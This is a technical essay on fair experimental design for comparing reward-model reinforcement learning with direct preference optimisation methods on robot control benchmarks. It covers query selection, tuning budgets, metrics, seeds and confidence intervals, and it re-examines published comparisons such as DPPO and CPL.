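Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the collection of behaviour from the choice of queries. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each candidate pair, x is the vector of differences between the features of the two trajectories, and a matrix V records what the oracle has already judged:

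V = λI + Σ x xᵀ

I is the identity matrix and λ is a small starting value. The program repeatedly picks the pair that raises the determinant of V the most. Suppose there are two features, speed and torque, and the earlier pairs differed only in speed. V then has 101 and 1 on its diagonal and a determinant of 101. Adding a pair that differs by 2 in speed would raise the determinant to 105, while adding one that differs by 2 in torque would raise it to 505, so the program picks the torque pair.

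The program also waits until the collected pairs would raise the determinant by a set factor before querying, so the oracle can answer a whole batch in parallel. In ten runs on a cart-and-pole balancing task, the version with this selection rule reached the highest return and needed far fewer queries than the version that labelled every pair. The task was simple and the preferences were simulated.

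If the experiment is meant to show which learning method is better, both sides should use the same selection rule. Random pairs from recent behaviour are the obvious choice because they need no reward model. The determinant rule can also be shared if both sides receive the features. If the experiment is meant to show which complete system to deploy, each side should use its own best rule.

Ensemble disagreement is an awkward way for both sides to choose queries. Assmus and colleagues suggest similar active selection for SP3O and mention the ensemble as a precedent. But a direct method that trains several reward models to choose its queries is no longer free of reward models, even if its policy never trains on their scores. It belongs in the second comparison, labelled as using reward models.

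### An exploration bonus for DPO

Online DPO has no mechanism for seeking out new behaviour beyond the randomness of its policy. Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the method that Xie and colleagues propose, adds one term to the loss:

loss = α · Σ log π(reference trajectory) + DPO loss on all labelled pairs

In each round, XPO samples one trajectory from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and the oracle compares them. The first term sums over all the reference trajectories so far. Minimising this term makes those trajectories less likely and other behaviour more likely. The coefficient α sets the strength of this effect, and at α = 0 the method is nearly Online DPO.

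The bonus term steers exploration towards possible higher returns rather than encouraging variety in general. In a deterministic environment, the ideal policy's log-ratio multiplied by β equals the return minus V(s₀), so a lower log-ratio at a given return implies a higher V(s₀). Among policies that fit the oracle's answers about equally well, the bonus therefore favours those that imply a higher return is still to be found. Either the policy finds it, or the next comparison shows that the optimism was misplaced.

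Xie and colleagues offer theory without experiments, and XPO would need some adaptation to work on a robot. If the second trajectory in each query comes from a random reference policy, the queries soon become useless, because a cheetah with a return of 2,000 beats one with −200 almost every time. The analysis also allows that trajectory to come from a randomly chosen earlier version of the policy, which would keep the comparisons closer. XPO's bonus also needs a limit, because a Gaussian policy can lower the log-density of a trajectory indefinitely.

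XPO's bonus changes the policy's training loss, so it is part of a direct method and there is no reason to give it to the reward-model side. But SAC already rewards randomness, and QPA performed worse when Hu and colleagues removed that reward. Comparing SAC with plain Online DPO therefore partly tests the difference in exploration.

### Where training starts

DPO depends on its starting policy more than reward-model RL does, because the starting policy is usually also the first reference policy. In DPO's closed-form solution, behaviour that the reference policy almost never produces stays rare unless its reward is very large compared with β.

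The policy also has to produce a behaviour before the oracle can prefer it. Suppose a fast gait on HalfCheetah requires two joints to push with a torque above 0.9 at the same time. A new policy with a mean torque of zero and a standard deviation of 0.27 exceeds 0.9 on a given joint about once in 2,300 steps, and on both joints together about once in 5 million. A run of a million steps will therefore probably contain no example. SAC faces the same difficulty at the start, but its reward for randomness can widen the range of torques it tries.

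Xie and colleagues study a problem with one decision and two actions. They prove that if a fixed reference policy rarely takes the better action, Online DPO has a constant probability of staying clearly below the best achievable score for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. These values depend on the scale of the reward and don't carry over to HalfCheetah. Updating the reference removes the pull back to the starting policy, but DPO still can't learn to favour the better action until that action has been sampled.

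Three starting points are common:

- **Random parameters.** This is the simplest start to match, but it is hard on DPO.
- **Unsupervised pre-training.** Hu and colleagues gave PEBBLE and QPA 9,000 steps of this label-free exploration. PEBBLE comes out of it with a policy and a buffer full of varied behaviour, while Online DPO as Assmus and colleagues run it can use only the policy.
- **Imitation.** A policy that copies demonstrations gives DPO a sensible reference and gives the oracle something worth judging from the first query. SAC may benefit less, because its critic still starts from nothing and can push the policy away from the copied behaviour before its estimates mean anything. Training the critic for a while with the policy frozen should reduce this problem.

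Both methods should start from the same policy parameters, which requires the same policy network. A mismatch is easy to miss when each method comes from its own codebase. Hu and colleagues' policies, with hidden layers of 1,024 units, had roughly 190 times as many parameters as Assmus and colleagues' policies, with hidden layers of 64.

No single starting point is neutral, so experimenters should run the comparison both from random parameters and from a mediocre imitation policy. They can train the imitation policy to copy an agent that was trained on the true reward and stopped early. They should report the imitation policy's true return, because a start close to the highest achievable return leaves little for either method to learn.

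### The four-cell design and its control

The basic experiment has four cells, with reward-model RL and DPO each run on fixed labels and on online labels. All four use the same total label budget. In the fixed cells, the oracle provides all the labels before training begins, using behaviour from the starting policy. In the online cells, it provides them over the course of the run.

Many published comparisons give one method online data and the other a fixed dataset. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024), for example, treats reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the online approach and DPO as the offline one, and judges RLHF superior, particularly when many online labels are available. That advantage may come from the online labels rather than from reinforcement learning. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024) acknowledges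 that a comparison with purely offline DPO is unfair and gives DPO an online phase. But the feedback in that phase is a numerical reward, so the comparison doesn't show what online preference queries would have added.

Of the four cells, the two with fixed labels still differ in more than method. The reward model scores new behaviour during training, while DPO trains only on the old pairs, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) notes for language models.

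The remedy is a control in which a learned reward model labels fresh pairs for DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the procedure for language models: generate several responses, score them with the reward model, pair the best with the worst, apply the DPO loss, and repeat. It calls this "Online DPO", though no new queries go to the preference oracle during training. On HalfCheetah, the control would run the current policy for several episodes from the same starting state and add up the predicted rewards in each. It should pair the episodes at random if the Online DPO cell does, because choosing the best and worst is also a selection rule.

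The table gives invented true returns for all five runs:

| Run | Oracle labels | Fresh behaviour | Policy learns by | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | Before training | Yes | SAC | 2,600 |
| Online reward model | Throughout | Yes | SAC | 4,000 |
| Fixed DPO | Before training | No | DPO | 1,500 |
| Online DPO | Throughout | Yes | DPO | 3,100 |
| Model-labelled DPO (control) | Before training | Yes | DPO | 2,300 |

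Subtracting one run from another then isolates a particular effect:

| Contrast | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Online reward model − online DPO | 900 | The methods, when both have online queries |
| Online reward model − fixed reward model | 1,400 | Online queries, for reward-model RL |
| Online DPO − fixed DPO | 1,600 | Online queries and fresh behaviour together, for DPO |
| Model-labelled DPO − fixed DPO | 800 | Fresh behaviour with a reward model's labels, for DPO |
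| Online DPO − model-labelled DPO | 800 | Online answers from the oracle in place of the model's labels, for DPO |
| Fixed reward model − model-labelled DPO | 300 | SAC against DPO, with the same reward model |

Without the control, online queries seem to help DPO more than the reward model, with gains of 1,600 and 1,400 respectively. The control shows that half of DPO's gain came from fresh behaviour, which the fixed reward model already had. The queries themselves therefore improved DPO by only 800, less than the reward model's 1,400.

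A reward model can label any number of pairs without further preference queries, so the control should train on no more fresh pairs than Online DPO does. A second version without this limit would show how much the extra labels help. The last contrast covers more than the update rule, because SAC gets a predicted reward at every step and can reuse old data, while DPO uses only which episode had the higher total.

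The control also has an online version, which refits the reward model to new oracle answers throughout training and trains DPO on the reward model's labels. If the budget allows only three runs, the best choice is this version and the two online cells. All three use online queries, and the control shows whether any advantage of reward-model RL comes from the reward model or from the reinforcement learning.

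## Tune both sides and measure the outcome

The comparison is unfair if the experimenter tunes one method and leaves the other at its defaults, even if both have the same labels, simulator time and starting policy. Online DPO needs values for β, the learning rate and the number of gradient steps per batch. The reward-model method needs learning rates for SAC and for the reward model, a segment length and a query schedule.

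### Unequal search

Suppose both methods average a true return of 3,000 on HalfCheetah whatever their settings, and single runs vary around this with a standard deviation of 400. An experimenter tries 20 settings for reward-model reinforcement learning and two for DPO, runs each once, and reports the best run of each method. On average, the best of 20 runs returns about 3,750 and the best of two about 3,230, so reward-model reinforcement learning appears to lead by about 520 even though the methods are equally good.

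Rerunning the winning settings with new random seeds removes this bias, because the new results don't depend on the luck that helped those settings win. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends a two-stage procedure. The experimenter first tests each setting over several runs and checks whether the best value lies at the edge of the range, in which case the range was too narrow. The experimenter then compares the chosen settings using new runs.

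Rerunning with fresh seeds doesn't remove the advantage of extra tuning if some settings really are better than others. If the average return varies across settings with a standard deviation of 400 and luck plays no part, the side with 20 tries gets the same lead of 520, however many times the runs are repeated. Giving both sides the same number of tuning runs, with settings drawn at random from ranges fixed in advance, removes this advantage. A method with more settings is then harder to tune, which is fair because its users would have the same difficulty.

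Ni and colleagues tried three decay rates for SENIOR's exploration bonus and reported the best result, but ran PEBBLE and QPA with the settings from their original papers. If the three rates were equally good and each average had a standard error of 15 points, picking the best would add about 13 points by luck. SENIOR led PEBBLE by 33 points, so that luck is unlikely to explain the lead. Driss and colleagues left less room for lucky tuning by using one weight for PB2's diversity bonus on all locomotion tasks and another on all navigation tasks.

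### Do tuning labels count?

Because a simulated oracle needs no human labour, experimenters easily forget how many labels a search uses. For PrefPPO on Meta-World, Lee and colleagues chose the interval between query sessions from four values and the number of queries per session from five. Trying all 20 combinations once, with 10,000 queries each, would take 200,000 answers. Repeating such a search for each new task would be impractical with human raters.

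Labels used for tuning should count towards the budget if a user would have to repeat the tuning. If settings found on one task work on the next, the search only has to be done once, and the experimenter can report its labels separately. B-Pref suggests that settings don't always carry over. Lee and colleagues optimised them independently for each environment, and the learning rate they chose for PEBBLE was five times as high for the two-legged Walker as for Quadruped.

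To measure how well tuned settings transfer, the experimenter can tune both methods on Walker-walk, freeze the settings and run them on HalfCheetah. In a second comparison, the experimenter can tune both methods on HalfCheetah itself and count every label used. Some settings, such as the timing of queries, need little tuning. When Lee and colleagues moved PEBBLE's queries towards the start or the end of training, neither schedule gave a big gain over an even one in most environments.

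Choosing settings by their true return also uses information that a user with only a preference oracle would lack. The experimenter can instead ask the oracle to compare trajectories from the candidate policies. A knockout tournament among 16 candidates needs 15 pairings, each with a few queries to reduce the effect of chance, and those queries also count as tuning labels.

### The reinforcement learning algorithm can decide the ranking

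PEBBLE and PrefPPO both fit a reward model with the same loss. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues also gave both the label-free exploration phase and the same rule for choosing queries, and they compared the two at convergence, so PPO's greater need for simulation doesn't explain the result. PEBBLE still did better in most environments, by a large margin on the arm tasks. The main remaining difference was the algorithm, SAC for PEBBLE and PPO for PrefPPO. (Network sizes and the length of the exploration phase differed as well.)

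Suppose that PrefPPO opens a drawer in 40 per cent of attempts, Online DPO in 60 and PEBBLE in 80. Online DPO would beat one reward-model method and lose to the other, so someone who used only one of them as the baseline could not conclude from the result whether direct methods beat reward models in general.

The experimenter should run the reward-model side with both SAC and PPO. PPO is the closer match to Online DPO because neither normally reuses old data. If Online DPO beats the PPO version but loses to the SAC version, SAC's reuse of old data is more likely than the reward model to explain the loss.

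### A run on the true reward

Each side also needs a reference run in which its algorithm trains on the true reward instead of preferences. For PEBBLE, this is SAC with the same network, environment steps and exploration phase, and for PrefPPO it is PPO. If SAC reaches only 2,500 on HalfCheetah, a preference-trained agent that reaches 2,400 has lost almost nothing by learning from preferences, and better labels would hardly help it.

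DPO can't train on numerical rewards. The closest equivalent is online DPO with a perfect oracle and a very large number of queries. For SP3O and ZPG, the experimenter can replace the estimated return differences with the true ones.

The true-reward run is only a rough upper limit. On the drawer-opening task, one of the preference methods that Katkuri and colleagues tested reached 92 per cent, while the Oracle baseline, presumably trained on the task's own reward, reached 86. The standard errors were 5 and 10 points, so chance could explain the difference, but a learned reward can also be easier to train on than the original.

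### Metrics and what they hide

In these formulas, J is the average true return over separate evaluation episodes that no learner trains on.

| Metric | Formula | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| True return | J = average over episodes of Σ r_t | How the robot earned the reward |
| Normalised return | (J − J_start) / (J_true − J_start) | Whether the true-reward run was any good |
| Success rate | Successful episodes / all episodes | Near misses, and how long success took |
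| Area under the curve | Average of J over evenly spaced evaluations | Whether the method was still improving at the end |
| Answers to a threshold | Smallest number of answers at which J ≥ target | Runs that never get there, and anything that happens afterwards |

True return should be the main metric on HalfCheetah. Both policies should choose actions by the same rule during evaluation, because if SAC applies its average torques while DPO's policy samples at random, the randomness alone can lower DPO's return. A few videos will show whether the cheetah is running or sliding on its head.

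**Normalised return** puts tasks with different reward scales on one scale. In the table's formula, J_start is the return of the starting policy and J_true is the return of the true-reward run, so 0 means no progress and 1 means the method matched the reference. B-Pref's version, J / J_true, doesn't subtract the starting return, so a warm start looks like learning. If imitation gives a return of 2,000, preference training raises it to 2,400 and the true-reward run reaches 5,000, B-Pref's ratio is 0.48, while the table's formula gives 0.13.

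The choice of reference can also reverse a ranking. Suppose PPO reaches a return of 2,700 with a reward model and 3,000 with the true reward, while SAC reaches 4,000 and 5,000. If starting returns are near zero, PPO scores 0.9 and SAC 0.8 relative to their own true-reward runs, even though the cheetah trained with SAC runs much faster. These scores show how much each method lost by learning from preferences, but to compare the methods with each other, the experimenter should use one reference for both.

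**Success rate** suits arm tasks, where partial progress counts for little, but it needs many episodes. Katkuri and colleagues tested each policy on 20 episodes, and Ni and colleagues used ten. If a policy succeeds half the time, the choice of episodes alone gives its measured success rate a standard error of 11 percentage points with 20 episodes and 16 with ten.

The area under the learning curve favours fast learning. Suppose method A reaches a return of 2,500 almost at once and stays there, while method B stays at zero for the first half of training and then jumps to 4,000. A has the larger area because it averages 2,500 over training and B averages 2,000, although B ends with the better policy. The area is the right measure if the robot has to be useful while it learns, but the final return is better if only the finished policy matters.

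The final return should not be confused with the highest return reached during training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) compared scores under the two measures on a set of Atari games. Switching measures changed scores by more than the actual difference between algorithms, and it had made the weaker of two algorithms look like the stronger. In preference learning, choosing the point in training with the highest return would also require access to the hidden reward.

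**Answers to a threshold**, the number of preference answers a run needs to reach a target score, is the most direct measure of label efficiency. If three runs out of five reach the target after 300, 400 and 500 answers and the others never do, averaging the successful runs gives 400 and hides the two failures. The experimenter should report that three of five succeeded and give the median over all five runs, counting each failure as needing more answers than any success. Here that median is 500. A run can also reach the target in a single evaluation by luck, so it is safer to require several successful evaluations in a row.

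Comparing methods at a single label budget can also mislead. In a simple navigation task, Driss and colleagues tested PB2 and QPA with four to ten queries. With four, PB2's average return was −211 and QPA's was −406, but with ten, QPA was slightly ahead, at −112 to PB2's −127. PB2 also did worse with eight queries (−179) than with six (−141). Extra labels rarely do harm, so that drop is probably noise, since there were only five runs. Plotting return against the number of queries shows both the change in ranking and the noise.

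### When labels and simulation trade off

Sometimes one method needs fewer answers and the other fewer environment steps. In that case the ranking depends on prices. Suppose A and B reach the same target return on a robot where every thousand steps costs $0.10:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 400 | 1,000 |
| Environment steps | 3 million | 1 million |
| Cost at $0.50 per answer | $500 | $600 |
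| Cost at $0.20 per answer | $380 | $300 |

A needs 600 fewer answers than B but two million more steps, which cost $200. The two therefore cost the same when an answer costs about $0.33, and B is cheaper below that price. If an experimenter reports both quantities, readers can apply their own prices, which they can't do if they are told only that A needs 60 per cent fewer labels.

The cost of tuning can outweigh all of this. If A needs nine tuning runs on every new task and B needs two, then at $0.50 per answer A costs $5,000 in total and B costs $1,800.

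### Diagnostics

A poor return may come from a reward model that has learned the wrong reward, a policy that fails to improve even when the reward is good, or an update that moves the policy too far. Three measurements help to distinguish these causes.

The first is the reward model's accuracy on fresh pairs:

accuracy = share of pairs in which the behaviour with the higher predicted return also has the higher true return

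The pairs used to measure accuracy should come from the current policy and must not include any the model has trained on. Accuracy counts easy and hard pairs equally, so it helps to report it separately for close pairs. An experimenter can measure DPO's accuracy the same way, using β times the summed log-ratio as the predicted return. If the reference is reset to the current policy every round, the measurement has to be made just before the reset, because afterwards every log-ratio is zero.

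The experimenter can check whether the policy is exploiting the reward model by plotting learned and true return during training. The policy is exploiting it if the learned return climbs while the true return falls. The scale of the learned reward can shift at every refit, so the experimenter should save trajectories from each stage and score them all with the same version of the model. For a finer check, Lee and colleagues plotted both rewards at each step of rollouts from PEBBLE's trained policies, and the two curves had similar shapes but different scales.

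Distance from the reference policy shows how far training has moved the policy:

distance = average over the current policy's steps of log[π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

For Online DPO, the experimenter should log the KL divergence per step, measured both from the policy at the start of each round and from the initial policy. The first measurement shows which rounds moved the policy too far. The second can be compared with the reward-model side if both began from the same policy. A large divergence isn't bad in itself, but it is a warning sign if it keeps growing and the true return doesn't.

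### Seeds and intervals

A random seed fixes the chance events in a run, such as the network's initial parameters, the starting states, the choice of pairs and the oracle's errors. One run per method compares two lucky or unlucky draws. Katkuri and colleagues give a vivid example from the drawer task. They had a vision-language model rank three images at a time and trained one reward model on the whole rankings and another on the pairs that each ranking implies. With one ranking per training iteration, the success rates were:

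| Seed | Whole rankings | Implied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 65% | 95% |
| 2 | 15% | 100% |
| 3 | 85% | 0% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% |
| Average | 49% | 55% |

Seed 2 on its own would suggest that implied pairs are far better, and seed 3 that they are useless.

A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses how uncertain an average is. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, it is

average ± t · s / √n

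where s is the standard deviation between runs, n the number of runs, and t a multiplier that equals 2.78 for five runs and 2.26 for ten. The half-width is therefore 1.24s with five runs and 0.72s with ten.

Shaded bands in published plots may show different quantities. Driss and colleagues plot one standard deviation, Katkuri and colleagues report one standard error (s / √n), and Lee and colleagues give 95 per cent intervals for their main results. For five runs, multiplying the standard error by 2.78 gives the half-width of a 95 per cent interval.

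The bootstrap doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution. A program draws n scores at random from the n real ones, with repeats allowed, and computes their average. It does this 10,000 times and uses the range of the middle 95 per cent of the averages as the interval. Patterson and colleagues recommend this method as the default, but it can't account for an event that didn't occur in any of the runs. In one of their tests, a standard algorithm failed badly in about 5 per cent of runs on a small navigation task. At that rate, a set of ten runs contains no such failure about 60 per cent of the time, and a set of five contains none 77 per cent of the time. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in that case, and 30 for a good estimate of the average.

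Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were reliable with about ten runs per task and too narrow with three. They used a stratified bootstrap, which resamples each game's runs separately, and pooled 26 Atari games, so ten runs per game gave 260 scores. Ten runs on HalfCheetah alone give only ten scores, which are a much weaker basis for an interval.

### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarising results across several tasks with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of all normalised scores and averages the rest. A few extreme scores can't dominate it, and it needs fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement.

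On a single task, the interquartile mean can hide important failures. Suppose eight HalfCheetah runs have returns of −100, 200, 3,800, 3,900, 4,000, 4,100, 4,200 and 4,300. The ordinary mean is 3,050, but the interquartile mean is 3,950 because it excludes the two best runs and both failures. Patterson and colleagues make the same objection and consider the interquartile mean most useful across collections of tasks. For HalfCheetah alone, the experimenter should report the ordinary mean and plot every run as a dot.

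Another useful summary is the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a random run of A beats a random run of B. With ten runs of each method, the experimenter counts A's wins among the 100 possible pairings. This ignores the size of the wins, so it is best reported alongside the difference in returns.

Agarwal and colleagues used these methods to re-examine nine continuous-control algorithms on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Most did not consistently rank above the algorithms that their papers claimed to beat.

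### Why five seeds can fail to separate two methods

Suppose method A is truly better than B by 500, and runs of each have a standard deviation of 600. With five runs each, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 380, and a typical 95 per cent interval runs from −375 to 1,375. An experiment like this detects the difference only about one time in five, and B comes out ahead about one time in ten.

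The navigation results from Driss and colleagues are uncertain. With four queries, PB2's average loss was about half of QPA's, but the standard deviations over five runs were 59 and 165. A t-interval for the gap of 194 runs from about −7 to 395. With ten queries, QPA had the lower average loss, but this result is even less certain, with a gap of 14 and an interval from about −17 to 46.

The interval has to be for the difference between the two methods, because a real difference can exist even when their separate intervals overlap.

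### Paired and repeated tests

If both methods run on the same seeds, the experimenter can subtract B's score from A's for each seed and test whether the average difference is zero:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

Pairing narrows the interval if a seed that is good for A also tends to be good for B. A shared imitation policy may create this correlation, because some starting policies are better than others. A shared seed alone often doesn't, because the learners soon visit different states. In the drawer results above, the correlation between the two columns is only about 0.08. With no correlation and five seeds, a paired interval is about 20 per cent wider than an unpaired one, because pairing leaves less information for estimating the spread.

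Katkuri and colleagues used paired tests throughout. On the drawer task, the model trained on one whole ranking per iteration succeeded 49 per cent of the time, while the model trained on four ordinary pairs succeeded 89 per cent of the time. Even this 40-point gap had a p-value of 0.093, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear about 9 per cent of the time if the methods were equal. The matching 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −10 to 90 points, so the data are consistent with no advantage as well as a very large one.

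Running many tests creates the opposite risk, a false positive. Comparing two equally good methods under four oracles and two starting policies takes eight tests, and if these are independent, the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 is 34 per cent. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, it is raised to match. Katkuri and colleagues compared training on whole rankings with training on implied pairs, using three ranking lengths on three tasks. The smallest of the nine p-values was 0.045, for a task with five-image rankings in which the robot pressed the button 26 per cent of the time after training on whole rankings and 7 per cent after training on implied pairs. Holm's correction multiplies this p-value by nine, giving 0.405, which is well above 0.05.

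Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests altogether, because readers take a high p-value as proof of no difference and enough data makes even a trivial difference significant. Reporting an interval for the difference avoids both mistakes. The experimenter should name one main comparison in advance, such as the difference in true return with online queries under the stochastic oracle, and report its interval. Holm's correction is still worthwhile for anyone who searches the remaining comparisons for significant differences.

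### How many runs to plan

A few pilot runs give a rough standard deviation σ. If δ is the smallest difference in return that would matter, the number of runs per method needed to detect it 80 per cent of the time is roughly

n = 16 · (σ / δ)²

When σ = 600, detecting a difference of 900 takes about eight runs per method, and detecting a difference of 500 takes about 24. Rare failures require more runs than the formula gives.

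Finding out which method gains more from online queries takes far more runs, because the answer depends on four averages instead of two, which raises the multiplier from 16 to 32. In the invented results for the four-cell design and its control, online queries added 1,400 for the reward model and 800 for DPO. Detecting that difference of 600 would take about 32 runs in each of the four groups. With ten runs per group, an experimenter can usually detect the lead of 900 between the two online methods, but can't usually tell which of them gained more from its queries.

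## Judge the published comparisons on fixed preference data

The best-known experiments comparing direct methods with reward models on control tasks use fixed preference data and recorded behaviour, with no new rollouts. Both approaches have access to the same data, but the reward-model approach also needs an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns only from recordings. If that algorithm performs badly, readers may wrongly blame the reward model.

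These experiments use two offline algorithms. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of actions that the recordings don't contain, while implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids estimating the value of such actions.

### A direct method on locomotion recordings

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPPO, which moves the policy's actions closer to those in the preferred segment than to those in the rejected one. It is not a version of DPO. A few hundred labels are too few to train the policy this way, so DPPO first trains a transformer, a network that reads a whole sequence, to predict which of two segments a person would prefer. The predictor then labels pairs from a much larger set of recordings, and the policy trains on those labels. DPPO therefore learns a model of preferences, but that model never gives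 a reward to a single step.

The main test used six D4RL datasets with human labels on 100-step segments. The HalfCheetah and Hopper "medium-replay" datasets had 500 labels each, and the other four had 100 each. An and colleagues labelled the HalfCheetah data themselves, preferring the robot that got further or, if both did about equally well, the steadier one.

The baseline was Preference Transformer, a transformer that learns a reward for each step, followed by IQL or CQL. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. The table gives averages over five seeds, with standard deviations for the two main rivals:

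| Dataset | IQL, true reward | CQL, true reward | Preference Transformer + CQL | Preference Transformer + IQL | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 44.3 | 45.7 | 27.1 | 42.3 ± 0.5 | 40.8 ± 0.4 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 100.5 | 84.1 | 49.1 | 59.7 ± 25.8 | 73.2 ± 4.7 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 74.8 | 80.0 | 52.8 | 43.3 ± 39.8 | 50.9 ± 5.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 85.2 | 88.5 | 77.1 | 83.6 ± 3.8 | 92.6 ± 0.7 |
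| Hopper, medium-expert | 84.1 | 103.7 | 89.2 | 67.8 ± 32.3 | 107.2 ± 5.2 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 107.5 | 108.4 | 77.7 | 109.8 ± 0.4 | 108.6 ± 0.1 |
| Average | 82.7 | 85.1 | 62.2 | 67.8 | 78.8 |

DPPO's average is 11 points above that of the better reward-model pipeline, but almost four fifths of this lead comes from the two Hopper datasets, where that pipeline's scores varied widely between runs. A 95 per cent interval for the difference is about 0 to 79 points on Hopper medium-expert and about −18 to 45 on Hopper medium-replay.

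The baseline also did much better when another team ran it. Hejna and colleagues reran Preference Transformer with IQL on four of the datasets while testing contrastive preference learning (CPL):

| Dataset | Baseline, first team | Baseline, rerun | DPPO | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 59.7 | 78.9 | 73.2 | 72.4 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 43.3 | 76.6 | 50.9 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 67.8 | 86.7 | 107.2 | 109.1 |
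| Walker, medium-expert | 109.8 | 110.2 | 108.6 | 109.2 |
| Average | 70.2 | 88.1 | 85.0 | 84.8 |

With the rerun baseline, DPPO no longer leads on average. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, because Hejna and colleagues reported the peak of the learning curve and used 500 labels on Walker medium-replay, where An and colleagues used 100. If that dataset is excluded, DPPO leads the rerun baseline by about 4 points, compared with 17 for the original baseline.

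CPL and DPPO score within 3 points of each other on all four datasets. For this test, Hejna and colleagues reused DPPO's code, including its preference predictor, and changed little besides the policy and its loss. The predictor and the recordings therefore probably affect these scores more than the exact form of the direct update does.

### How much the offline learner explains

DPPO's most striking result is on a task where a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom manipulates a pen. Over two datasets with 100 human labels each, DPPO averaged 75.7 and Preference Transformer with IQL averaged 48.0. But IQL reached only 52.6 with the true reward, so a perfect reward model would have closed less than 5 points of the 28-point gap. An and colleagues suspect that the baselines' value estimates break down with so many action dimensions, which would be a weakness of the offline learner.

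On Kitchen, where a robot arm has to complete several household tasks in order, DPPO scored 51.0. CQL scored only 13.2 with the learned reward, but it also scored only 11.8 with the true one, so its failure is not evidence against reward models. IQL scored 44.1 with the learned reward and 54.7 with the true one.

Some of DPPO's remaining lead on Kitchen comes from a penalty used in training. It discourages the predictor from strongly preferring one of two segments that overlap almost completely, since no person could tell them apart. When An and colleagues added this penalty to the reward model, IQL's Kitchen average rose from 44.1 to 49.4, within 2 points of DPPO. (They list the same score and spread for both Kitchen datasets, which may be a copying error.) On the pen task, the penalty added only 4 points.

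The locomotion results are less favourable to the reward model. Replacing the true reward with the learned one lowered IQL's score by 15 points and CQL's by 23, so reward quality did matter there.

A further control would separate the two explanations. The reward model would label the unlabelled pairs by summing its predicted rewards over each segment, and DPPO's policy would train on those labels. If DPPO keeps its lead, the gain comes from the policy update rather than from avoiding a reward model.

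An and colleagues did run a test, though on a language model, in which DPPO and PPO both trained on fresh text judged by the same predictor. Human raters preferred DPPO's answers to the original model's in 69.7 per cent of 300 trials, and PPO's in 66.7 per cent. The 3-point gap has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so chance could easily explain it.

### Dense and sparse labels

CPL's main test used six Meta-World robot-arm tasks. Hejna and colleagues recorded 2,500 episodes per task from a partly trained policy and cut them into 64-step segments. A program labelled the segments by regret, which is the kind of label CPL assumes, using the value function of an agent that always succeeded. The reward-model baseline, P-IQL, fits a reward model, then uses it to train a policy with IQL. Hejna and colleagues argue that regret labels should help P-IQL too.

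The sparse dataset had 20,000 segments in 10,000 pairs. The dense one had only 2,500 segments but a label for every possible pair, about 3.1 million in total. These labels are far from independent, since a consistent judge could rank 2,500 segments with roughly 25,000 pairwise comparisons. That is still two and a half times the number in the sparse dataset.

Hejna and colleagues report that, in experiments with four seeds, CPL beat the other methods on five of the six tasks with sparse labels, and that dense labels suited it even better. But its average success rate hardly changed, at 67.9 per cent with sparse labels and 66.6 per cent with dense ones. CPL did about as well with dense labels and an eighth of the behaviour data. When policies learned from images, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on a fifth with dense labels, but the two were about equal with sparse labels.

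Tuning may explain CPL's advantage with dense labels. In another test, Hejna and colleagues kept 5,000 segments and increased the number of comparisons. CPL improved on every task except Plate Slide, while P-IQL gained less and sometimes got worse. They had tuned all methods at 10,000 comparisons and left the settings unchanged. On Door Open, the reward model's training loss was near zero with two comparisons per segment but about 0.16 with sixteen, so it no longer fitted its labels. Longer training or a larger network might have fixed this, so the result is weak evidence against reward models in general.

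CPL is clearly more efficient than P-IQL. When learning from images, it took 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, while P-IQL took 16.5 hours and used 9.6 million.

### New recordings reversed the ranking

Two years later, Cho and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same six tasks with new recordings. They also tested policy-labelled preference learning (PPL), which takes into account which policy produced each segment. Some datasets came from a policy that succeeded about half the time, and others mixed in a second policy with a 20 per cent success rate. These are average success rates over the six tasks, with four seeds per task:

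| Recordings | Labels | Imitating preferred segments | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | Dense | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| One policy | Sparse | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Two policies | Dense | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Two policies | Sparse | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

P-IQL beat CPL in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset. Simply imitating the preferred segments beat CPL in 21, so CPL's use of the rejected segments seems to have hurt its performance overall.

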